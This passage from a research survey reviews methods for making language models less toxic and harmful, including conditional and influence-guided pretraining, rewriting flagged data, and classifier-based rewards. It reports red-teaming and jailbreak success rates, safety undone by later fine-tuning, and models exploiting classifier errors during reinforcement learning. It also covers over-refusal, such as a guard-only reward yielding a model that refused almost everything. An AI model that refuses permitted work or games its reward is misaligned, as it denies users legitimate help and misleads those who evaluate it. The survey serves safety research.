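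Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to draw out offensive replies, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. Replies to the worst prompt found for each model had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood training. Average toxicity was still rising for every method after ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker would have done better. Detoxify scored both the training data and these replies, which probably makes the methods that used it look better than they are.

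Conditional training gave weaker results on code. Filtering beat it at following a Python style guide. On a test of writing working programs, these methods trailed ordinary training by more than they had on the language tests. Only filtering matched ordinary training, on the version of the test that allowed 100 attempts at each problem.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes labeling text with either a toxicity score or a plain statement that the text is toxic or non-toxic, instead of a special token. The score reduced toxicity probability by 54% and the statement by 61%, without harming performance on five language benchmarks. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 obtained good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

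### Whether labels have to come early

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a developer could pretrain a model without labels and add them later. They fine-tuned models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training data, using labels for about as long as the remaining training would have lasted. Both models ended up more toxic than the one trained with labels throughout, and the later switch gave the worse result. An experiment on leaking personal information showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.0013 for labels throughout, 0.0018 for the earlier switch and 0.0023 for the later one (lower is better).

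The comparison is a little unfair to fine-tuning because introducing new tokens to a trained model set it back for about 100 million tokens of text, roughly a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the fine-tuning methods that needed no new tokens also did worse than conditional pretraining. Korbak and colleagues point out that even the shorter run devoted a much larger share of training to fine-tuning than developers usually do.

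### Penalising words instead of sentences

The penalty on "are" in the worked example would disappear if the labels marked only the offensive word. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) labels each token by estimating its effect on the model. It uses Detoxify to select about 10,000 toxic continuations, along with harmless ones, from *RealToxicityPrompts*. For each token in the training data, it then estimates how much learning that token would raise the probability of the toxic continuations, and subtracts the same estimate for the harmless ones. The subtraction matters because a word like "the" helps a model predict any text.

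The estimate is called an influence function. It uses the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights, and an approximation of how sensitive the model is to changes in those weights. Coalson and colleagues take the tokens with the highest 1% of scores, giving priority to documents that contain many of them, and add their immediate neighbours. They stop when they have selected 2% of all tokens. Training then minimises

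Loss = −Σ log *p*(*w*), over ordinary tokens, + λ Σ log *p*(*w*), over selected tokens

where λ is the strength of the penalty, set to 1, and each probability again depends on the earlier text. If the method selects "idiot", lowering its probability from 0.20 to 0.01 reduces its part of the loss from −1.61 to −4.61. Meanwhile, "You" and "are" remain ordinary words that the model learns to predict.

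This penalty is harsher than unlikelihood. Once a word is very improbable, log(1 − *p*) is almost zero, so lowering *p* further gains little, but log *p* keeps falling without limit. Penalizing whole sentences this way would probably ruin the model, so the method needs labels precise enough to leave nearly all the text unpenalized.

Deleting whole documents by their influence scores worked badly. When Coalson and colleagues removed up to 10% of the training data this way, toxicity fell by no more than 10%. Removing half the data lowered toxicity by a third but raised perplexity by 21%. A long document with one abusive sentence is mostly harmless, so labeling it as a whole means either keeping the abuse or discarding the harmless text around it.

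The table shows their results for a model with 1 billion parameters. Toxicity is the expected maximum over 25 continuations. The second classifier was trained to detect implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping.

| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Toxicity, Detoxify | Toxicity, second classifier | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 0.585 | 0.548 | 18.74 | 0.509 |
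| Toxic training examples removed | 0.375 | 0.404 | 18.58 | 0.491 |
| Fine-tuned on human preferences | 0.437 | 0.401 | 19.14 | 0.544 |
| Separate scoring model in use | 0.162 | 0.286 | not reported | 0.522 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 | 22.22 | 0.464 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity to a fifth of its original level as measured by Detoxify, which was also used to choose the reference examples, and to a little under half as measured by the second classifier. The two classifiers measure different things, but the smaller reduction is a better guide to what a reader would notice. IF-Guide has the lowest toxicity on both.

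IF-Guide also did better than a separate model that scored and adjusted the next word during use, which is unusual for a method that works only in training. Its advantage came entirely from toxic prompts, where IF-Guide scored 0.160 and the separate model scored 0.275 (lower is better). After harmless prompts, the separate model did better, scoring 0.048 to IF-Guide's 0.076.

Pretraining with IF-Guide raised perplexity from 18.74 to 22.22. Coalson and colleagues expect this increase to shrink with more data, since they trained on only 1 billion tokens, repeated four times. When they applied the penalty by fine-tuning ordinary models, toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, about as much as in pretraining, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. This complicates Korbak and colleagues' conclusion that labels should be there from the start. Early labeling may matter more when the labels are tokens,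 which a model needs time to associate with a kind of text, than when they are used to penalize particular words.

A gentler option than deletion is to keep flagged text as context without training the model to predict it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) does this by excluding flagged tokens from the loss. If someone writes "You are an idiot" and gets a calm answer, the model is trained to produce the answer but not the insult, whereas deletion would have removed both.

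Wang and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A simple detector built on the resulting model's internal representations recognised toxic comments better than one built on a model trained on the same Reddit text in the ordinary way. The model also wrote much less toxic text. Training on only the harmless sentences from those documents did not improve recognition, so the toxic sentences seem to have been necessary.

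They also tried unlikelihood training, but only on sentences that their classifier scored above 0.99, because penalising less certain ones made the model slightly worse. Even then, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the version that computed no loss on flagged words. When the classifier flags a harmless sentence by mistake, skipping the loss only removes a little training data, while a penalty trains the model not to write that sentence. A developer with an imprecise classifier therefore has good reason to skip the loss on flagged text rather than penalise it.

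Wang and colleagues also object to control tokens because, as in 2020, anyone who downloads the weights can select the toxic setting. Ignoring the flagged words avoids this problem, though the model may still learn toxic language from sentences the classifier misses.

### Rewriting what the classifier flags

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score web text for harm from 0 to 5, and trained a small classifier on 10,000 examples labelled this way. To filter 600 billion tokens, they scored each text with both this classifier and a general-purpose language model, and used the higher score so that they were less likely to miss harmful text.

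The score determined what happened to a text:

- Text with a score of 0 stayed as it was.
- For scores of 1 to 3, another language model rewrote the text with explanation and context. In one example, the caption of a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The collection of rewritten text came to 100 billion tokens.
- Text with a score of 4 or 5 became the basis for dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a reasoned refusal. A language model then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

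Maini and colleagues also inserted a harmfulness tag into unsafe text, at random positions amounting to 5% of its length. The tag never appeared in safe text. Like Korbak and colleagues' tokens, the tag taught the model to associate a marker with a kind of content, but here the model's prediction of the marker serves as a warning during use. A procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations at each step, checks how likely the tag is to come next after each one, and discards the half where it is most likely.

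After pretraining, every model, including an ordinary one trained on unfiltered text, received the same kind of instruction and safety fine-tuning. This cut the attack success rate to 1.6% on the ordinary model and 0.7% on the safety-pretrained one. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and tried the harmful requests again.

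| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6 |
| With refusals also added | 25.1 |
| With moral lessons also added | 23.0 |
| With harmfulness tags also added, and SafeBeam in use | 8.3 |

Harmless fine-tuning undid most of the ordinary model's safety, much as ordinary conversation had erased the non-sequiturs in 2020. Changing the pretraining data made the safety more durable, mostly through rewriting and refusals. Maini and colleagues call moral education the largest improvement, but it added less than the refusals did, whether the resulting rate is the 20.0% they state or the 23.0% in their chart.

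The fall from 23.0% to 8.3% in the last row depends on SafeBeam, a special procedure used when the model generates text. SafeBeam needs no second model, so the developer does not have to package and run a classifier. But it requires extra computation for every word, and anyone with the weights can generate text without it. Without SafeBeam, safety pretraining lowers the rate from 38.8% to 23.0%, which is the directly comparable improvement.

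Learning the tag early seems to have helped. After the mathematics training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when Maini and colleagues had introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when it had been in the pretraining data. Other researchers had proposed adding such a marker during fine-tuning. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025), for example, fine-tunes a model to insert a special token when its own answer turns harmful.

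Surprisingly, training on only the safest text made the model easier to attack than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think the model had not learned how to respond to unsafe content because it had never been trained on any. A difference of five percentage points between two training runs would not settle this on its own, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports the same pattern, with safe-only training producing the least safe models before any instruction tuning. Under ordinary sampling, the safest models were trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, before the other material was introduced. With a version of SafeBeam, introducing tagged unsafe text as early as possible worked best.

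A harmless text that the classifier wrongly scores 2 is rewritten more cautiously, while one it scores 4 is turned into an example of refusal. Taking the higher of two scores makes both errors more common. However, GPT-4o-mini rated the safety-pretrained model at least as helpful as the ordinary one on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, so the errors did not produce obvious over-refusal.

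### Adding toxic text on purpose

Maini and colleagues still removed or rewrote most harmful text, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added it in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion parameters on C4, the filtered web collection that Welbl and colleagues had used, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The amount of C4 stayed the same while the 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% across models, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They added no labels, so the models learned to predict the abuse like any other text.

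They then tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose data was 10% 4chan. Perspective scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | *RealToxicityPrompts*, no 4chan | *RealToxicityPrompts*, 10% 4chan |
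|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

As expected, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the one trained without them before treatment, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, is the most relevant treatment for a developer who wants nothing extra running during use. It lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score on *RealToxicityPrompts* from 46.1 to 13.0 but barely changed the other model's score. The two models had nearly the same loss on ordinary web text, at 2.73 and 2.71.

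During use, steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Strong steering of the 4chan model gave the lowest toxicity scores, but it also raised the model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, because their losses were similar, at 2.85 and 2.88. The 4chan model was still much better on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3.

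Li and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the directions that represent them overlap. They measure a concept's overlap, or entanglement, as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's, where 0 means the directions are perpendicular and 1 means they lie along the same line. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, a concept that was rare in the data overlapped heavily with others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has rarely seen it cannot suppress it without disturbing other concepts.

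The evidence from the language models is consistent with this but modest. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from different parts of each network. The classifiers for the model trained on 25% 4chan data were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than those for the clean model, although the best ones improved noticeably. The two models also differed little under deliberate attack. With strong steering, automatically generated prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 prompts.

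These models are small and were trained on little data by current standards, with two runs for each mixture. The best share of 4chan data under steering was about 10%, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find their own best share by experiment. The toxicity scores all come from Perspective. Welbl and colleagues showed, using human raters, that Perspective's ratings become less reliable as toxic text gets rarer.

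### Reconciling this with filtering

In both the filtering experiments and the 4chan experiment, less toxic training text led to less toxic output before any later training. Both also indicate that exposure to toxic text helps a model recognize it, since Welbl and colleagues found that strict filtering made a model less useful for detecting toxicity. The disagreement is about models that have had the later training nearly all chatbots now receive, which Welbl and colleagues did not study.

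The kind of harm probably matters too. Training on insults may make them easier to suppress later, but text about biological threats is harmful because of the knowledge in it. Keeping that text with a label would lose the durability that O'Brien and colleagues gained by deleting it.

A direct test would prepare one large collection in four ways, with flagged text deleted, left alone, tagged, or kept as context but excluded from the training loss. The four resulting models would go through identical safety training, and people would judge their replies to hostile and harmless messages. The test would also need to include fine-tuning by someone trying to undo the safety training. If that returned the models to their state before safety training, the 4chan model's score on *RealToxicityPrompts* would go back to 46.1 and the clean model's to 31.2, and a developer who planned to publish the weights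 would have been better off leaving out the abusive text.

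## Using a classifier's verdict as a reward, 2022 to 2026

In most of the methods described so far, a classifier labels text and the model learns to predict that text or to avoid it. In reinforcement learning, the classifier's output becomes the reward. Quark was a partial step toward this in 2022, but it still trained the model to imitate graded text. When the model learns from the reward alone, the developer doesn't have to write or choose a safe response. The model finds one by trial and error, and which one it finds depends on exactly what the reward measures.

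### Scoring a group of responses

A common version of the procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, use it to train language models to rewrite toxic sentences as harmless ones with the same meaning:

1. The model writes several versions of the same sentence.
2. A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that each version is non-toxic, and a second model measures how close its meaning is to the original. The reward is a weighted sum of the two.
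3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This gives each version its "advantage".
4. Training raises the probability of versions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A limit on the size of each update, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, keep the changes gradual.

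Suppose a chatbot answers a harmful request eight times, and a guard model labels two answers safe (reward 1) and six unsafe (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each safe answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each unsafe one −0.58. If all eight answers had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that request. So the method can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows some of the time.

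Yu and colleagues include similarity of meaning in the reward because otherwise a model could score well by rewriting any insult as "Have a nice day." A chatbot trained only to be safe could score well just as easily by refusing.

### Telling good refusals from bad ones

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a reward that depends on whether a refusal is appropriate. The usual reward came from human raters, and where the raters had been given vague instructions, the model learned to answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. For example, an early GPT-4 gave general steps for making a bomb but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes.

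OpenAI added what it called rule-based reward models, which were GPT-4 itself used as a classifier. The classifier received a response, sometimes the prompt as well, and a human-written rubric. One example rubric had four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a bad style (such as an evasive one), a response with disallowed content, and a safe response that was not a refusal. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful prompts and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

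GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. OpenAI had changed much else between the two models, so the classifiers may account for only part of the drop.

OpenAI researchers tested a later version of the idea more carefully in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). They first tried to do without it by asking experienced annotators to rate responses from 1 to 7 and training a reward model to predict the ratings. The first chatbot trained on this reward scored perfectly on safety but also refused every safe prompt in the test.

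The problem was that only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal that annotators had rated badly, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored refusing a safe request almost as highly as answering it helpfully. Safety examples were only 1% of the reward model's training data, but this imbalance was enough to make the chatbot much worse. Mu and colleagues fixed it by adding a badly rated refusal to every safe prompt, much as Meta's researchers had given BlenderBot 3 examples of when not to change the subject.

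Their alternative replaces the overall rating with simple yes-or-no statements, called propositions, such as "the response contains an apology", "the response refuses" and "the response is judgmental". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each is true. The total reward is

*R* = *R*(helpfulness) + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a probability from the grader, or a combination of several, and each *w* is a weight. *R*(helpfulness) comes from a reward model trained on ordinary requests with no safety data.

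To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write good and bad responses to each prompt, and minimised

Loss = max(0, 1 + *R*(worse response) − *R*(better response))

averaged over pairs. Suppose that, for a request the model should refuse, the helpfulness score is 2.0 for a harmful answer and 0.5 for a polite refusal. The loss is then 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the weighted propositions subtract 2 from the harmful answer and add 1 to the refusal, the totals are 0 and 1.5, and the loss is zero. There are only about 20 weights for each kind of response, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers needed just 518 hand-labelled responses, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

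One of the propositions is "illogical continuation", with the example "Lets talk about something else. Do you like pizza?" OpenAI's reward treated this as a fault in 2024, but baked-in training had taught BlenderBot to give almost exactly the same response in 2020.

The table compares three large models, each trained with a different reward. The researchers themselves judged the responses in the first two columns, without knowing which model had written them. The third column covers 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, scored by Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta that was not used in the training.

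| Reward | Safe prompts not refused (%) | Responses without disallowed content (%) | The same, unsafe prompts only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1 | 93.6 | 85.7 |
| With human safety ratings, corrected | 84.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| With rule-based reward | 97.0 | 97.3 | 95.2 |

Most of the prompts used for the second column were safe to answer, so all three models look safer there than in the third. On the unsafe prompts, the model with the rule-based reward produced disallowed content about four times as often as the one trained on human ratings (4.8% against 1.2%), but it refused only 3% of safe prompts, compared with 15% for the other model.

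Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into an F1 score. The model trained with the rule-based reward scores highest, at 97.1%, but the model with no safety reward scores 95.8%, ahead of the model trained on human ratings at 91.7%. This ranking results from giving refusals of safe requests the same weight as answers to harmful ones, so a developer who worries more about harm could reasonably choose the model trained on human ratings.

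The grader's quality mainly affected over-refusal. Mu and colleagues tried four sizes of grader, whose accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% to 94%. The trained model's safety stayed about the same, but it over-refused less as the grader got larger. With a poor grader, the reward seems to have encouraged refusing more consistently than any other behaviour. A developer who tested only for harmful output would not have noticed that the grader was bad.

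Training on a higher proportion of prompts that called for refusal made the model safer but more prone to over-refuse, and training on a higher proportion of safe prompts did the opposite. The rule-based reward had little effect on general ability. On four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained with it scored within about 1.5 percentage points of the model trained only for helpfulness.

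### Scoring the answer instead of the request

These rewards require deciding whether each prompt calls for an answer or a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that a model trained this way pays too much attention to how a request sounds. They used two wordings to ask OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. The model refused the blunter request and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

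For GPT-5, OpenAI moved the judgement from the request to the response. One reward model scores safety, *s*, from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for none. Another scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as direct answers. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

In an example with invented scores, full instructions for something dangerous might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might have *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. General safety advice that points to the manufacturer's documentation might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. If the scores were added instead, the dangerous answer would get 1.0 and the refusal 1.1, nearly the same reward. Multiplying them means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation.

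Because the safety score is graded, a minor violation also reduces the reward without eliminating it. A curt refusal receives little reward, so training favors responses that are both safe and useful. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

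Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects. A language model graded the responses. The model trained with the new method gave safer responses to ambiguous requests than the one trained on refusals, and about equally safe responses to clearly harmless or malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, the new method's scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

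Some of that point comes from the scale, on which a curt refusal scores 1 and a response with safety education scores 2, though a person with a malicious request might not find the second helpful. The human comparison is better evidence. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% of the other's.

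The unsafe responses that remained also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed a similar shift. The one regression in the controlled experiment was that the new method was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

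### A guard model's verdict as the whole reward

OpenAI's rewards all included some measure of whether the model had helped. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B without such a measure. Qwen3-4B is a chatbot with 4 billion parameters that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The reward came from Qwen3Guard, a guard model of the same size that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe and also identifies whether a response is a refusal. Its average F1 on English responses is about 84%.

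The first reward used only the safety label:

*r* = 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise

The second, called the hybrid reward, added a helpfulness score, *h*, from a separate reward model:

*r* = min(−10, *h*) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
*r* = min(−5, *h*) if the answer is a refusal
*r* = *h* otherwise

"Min" means the smaller of the two numbers, so the reward is at most −10 for an unsafe response and at most −5 for a refusal. The table shows both rewards for three possible responses to a harmful request, using invented helpfulness scores.

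| Response | Helpfulness score | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | 6 | 0 | −10 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| Safe, helpful answer | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The guard-only reward is the same for the refusal and the helpful answer. If these three responses formed a group, both would have an advantage of 0.71, and training would make both more likely. Under the hybrid reward, the refusal's reward would be slightly below the group's average, with an advantage of −0.23, so training would make it less likely.

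A tie alone does not explain why a model would learn to prefer refusing. The preference probably arises because Qwen3Guard labels almost any refusal safe but sometimes flags an attempt at a helpful answer, correctly or not. Refusals would then receive a higher average reward over many prompts.

The Qwen team took its training prompts from the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, which also contains harmless requests that resemble them. For each prompt, Qwen3-4B first generated eight responses, and the team dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. This left 13,700 examples for answering with reasoning and 6,700 for answering without it.

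Two other models judged safety afterwards: WildGuard, a guard model from outside the Qwen team, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose language model. WildGuard also counted refusals.

| Qwen3-4B | Safe, WildGuard (%) | Safe, Qwen3-235B (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | | |
| Before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 |
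| *With reasoning* | | | |
| Before training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 |
| Hybrid reward | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 |

The guard-only reward produced a model that was almost perfectly safe and almost always refused. The hybrid reward kept most of the safety gain, and the model refused less often than before training.

How much of the gain the hybrid reward kept depends on the judge. It cut the share of unsafe responses without reasoning by 95% as measured by WildGuard (from 35.3% to 1.9%), but by 74% as measured by Qwen3-235B (from 52.5% to 13.5%). The two judges' results agree for the guard-only model, because refusals are easy to recognize as safe, but differ for the hybrid model, because it tries to answer and it is harder to judge whether an answer to a harmful request gives too much away. The experiment had no human judges to resolve the difference.

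The Qwen team kept Qwen3Guard out of the safety evaluation. As in the BlenderBot 3 tests, an evaluation that used the training classifier would have counted that classifier's mistakes as successes. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse than it was for BlenderBot, because a model that keeps trying new responses can find and exploit classifier errors that never appeared in a fixed set of training text.

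A second classifier only helps if its mistakes differ from the first's. Qwen3-235B is not fully independent of Qwen3Guard, because the team used an earlier version of it, among other Qwen models, to label Qwen3Guard's training data. Shared mistakes would normally make a judge too lenient, yet Qwen3-235B was the stricter of the two. The true rate could therefore be lower than 86.5%, although a judge that is too strict would produce the same pattern.

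### What the refusal rate covers

The 96.6% refusal rate appears to measure over-refusal, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not state which prompts the rate covers. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and over-refusal is usually measured on harmless prompts. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), for example, uses the 210 for over-refusal and the 2,000 for safety.

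The published refusal rates of 5.3% and 96.6% must include harmful prompts, unless the team averaged several responses to each prompt. A single response to each of the 210 harmless prompts could not give either figure. Eleven refusals would be 5.2% and 12 would be 5.7%, while 202 would be 96.2% and 203 would be 96.7%.

If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model refused about 2,135 of them. Even if it refused every harmful prompt, it also wrongly refused at least 135 harmless ones, or 64% of them. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, many developers would want a rate that high, and the table contains no direct evidence of over-refusal.

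The model's scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science hardly changed, so it cannot have been refusing ordinary questions. But a model could answer those normally and still refuse most of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, because they look like harmful ones.

With harmful prompts included, the hybrid model's 5.3% refusal rate also means that it would have answered at least 94% of the harmful requests with something other than a refusal, as its reward encouraged. The formula penalises every refusal, even of a request for help with a murder, and the training contained no harmless prompts, for which a low refusal rate would make more sense. Like OpenAI's safe-completions, this approach relies on the model finding a response that addresses the request without causing harm. It also relies on the guard model to detect when the response fails to do so, which makes the 11.6-point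 gap between the two judges more worrying than it would be for a model that refused.

The effects on general ability were mixed.

| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | | | |
| Before training | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Guard-only reward | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid reward | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
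| *With reasoning* | | | | |
| Before training | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid reward | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to another model's, and the other three test mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The hybrid reward improved the Arena-Hard score, as expected, since it includes helpfulness. The Qwen team concludes that the model keeps its general ability, and most of the results in the table support this. But with reasoning, the score on GPQA, the science test, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so some of this drop could be chance, but it is large enough to justify a second run.

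### Over-refusal in other training runs

Other developers have met the same problem in different settings. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained language models that search the web and tested them on 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The refusal rate was below 15% with a reward for helpfulness and more than twice as high without it. Some of these refusals were not really failures, because OR-Bench also counted responses that declined one part of a request and offered a useful alternative. The same difficulty affects any refusal rate once models learn to give partial answers.

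A guard model can still supply the safety part of a mixed reward. *RUBAS* (2026) studies agents that use software tools. It includes a comparison method in which Qwen3Guard gives each response +1 or −1 for safety, and a second score measures whether the agent completed the task.

Adding harmless tasks to the training reduces the problem but may not remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection safety-trained a model on harmless, ambiguous and harmful tasks together, using a language-model judge designed to score responses to all three. During reinforcement learning, the model's score for refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3%, but its score for complying with harmless ones still fell by 10.5%. A later stage of training lowered the first score by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the model ended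 up about 3.5% better at refusing harmful requests than it started, and about 1.6% worse at complying with harmless ones. Reflection saw the same swing throughout its training runs. A developer who measured the model only at the end of reinforcement learning would have overestimated both the improvement and the decline.

### When the classifier stays in use

A different reward makes sense if a classifier will keep screening the model's output after training. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, point out that developers often train a model to avoid being filtered, and that this can leave its responses just on the safe side of the threshold, where classifiers make most of their mistakes. They argue that the system as a whole would work better if each response were either clearly safe or so clearly unsafe that the filter would catch it. They call their method Boundary Guidance.

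Their theorem makes the argument precise. Let *t* be the classifier's score for a response, with higher scores meaning more likely to be harmful, and let τ be the threshold at which the filter starts blocking. *U*₀(*t*) is the average value of showing the user a response with that score, and *U*₁(*t*) is the average value of blocking it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- *U*₀ never rises as *t* rises, because showing a response gets no better as it becomes more likely to be harmful.
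- *U*₁ never falls as *t* rises, because blocking becomes more likely to be right.
- The threshold is in the best place, which is where showing and blocking are equally good: *U*₀(τ) = *U*₁(τ).

The value of the whole system is then the larger of *U*₀(*t*) and *U*₁(*t*), and the theorem states that it is lowest at the threshold. The proof takes one line. For any score below τ,

*U*₁(*t*) ≤ *U*₁(τ) = *U*₀(τ) ≤ *U*₀(*t*)

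so showing the response is the better choice, and its value is at least as high as at the threshold. The same reasoning with the roles reversed covers scores above τ. Moving away from the threshold in either direction can therefore only help.

Ball and Haupt turn this into the reward

*R* = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

where *u* is a helpfulness score from a reward model and the second term is the distance from a threshold of 0.5. They trained four models on 7,880 prompts, of which 4,000 were attempts to get round safety training, 3,000 were harmless instructions and 880 were harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 supplied *t* and also acted as the filter. GPT-4.1 rated what came through the filter for harm, from 0 to 3, and for helpfulness, from 1 to 4. Blocked responses automatically received the best score for harm and the worst for helpfulness.

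The table also includes models that Ball and Haupt trained on *u* alone, without the distance term.

| Model | Harm before | Harm, Boundary Guidance | Harm, *u* alone | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness, Boundary Guidance | Helpfulness, *u* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.76 |
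| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.79 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harm in all four models with little effect on helpfulness. But for the three Qwen models, training on helpfulness alone did about as well, so little of the improvement can be attributed to the distance term. Presumably the helpfulness model already preferred harmless responses. The distance term clearly reduced harm only for Gemma. Each result comes from a single training run.

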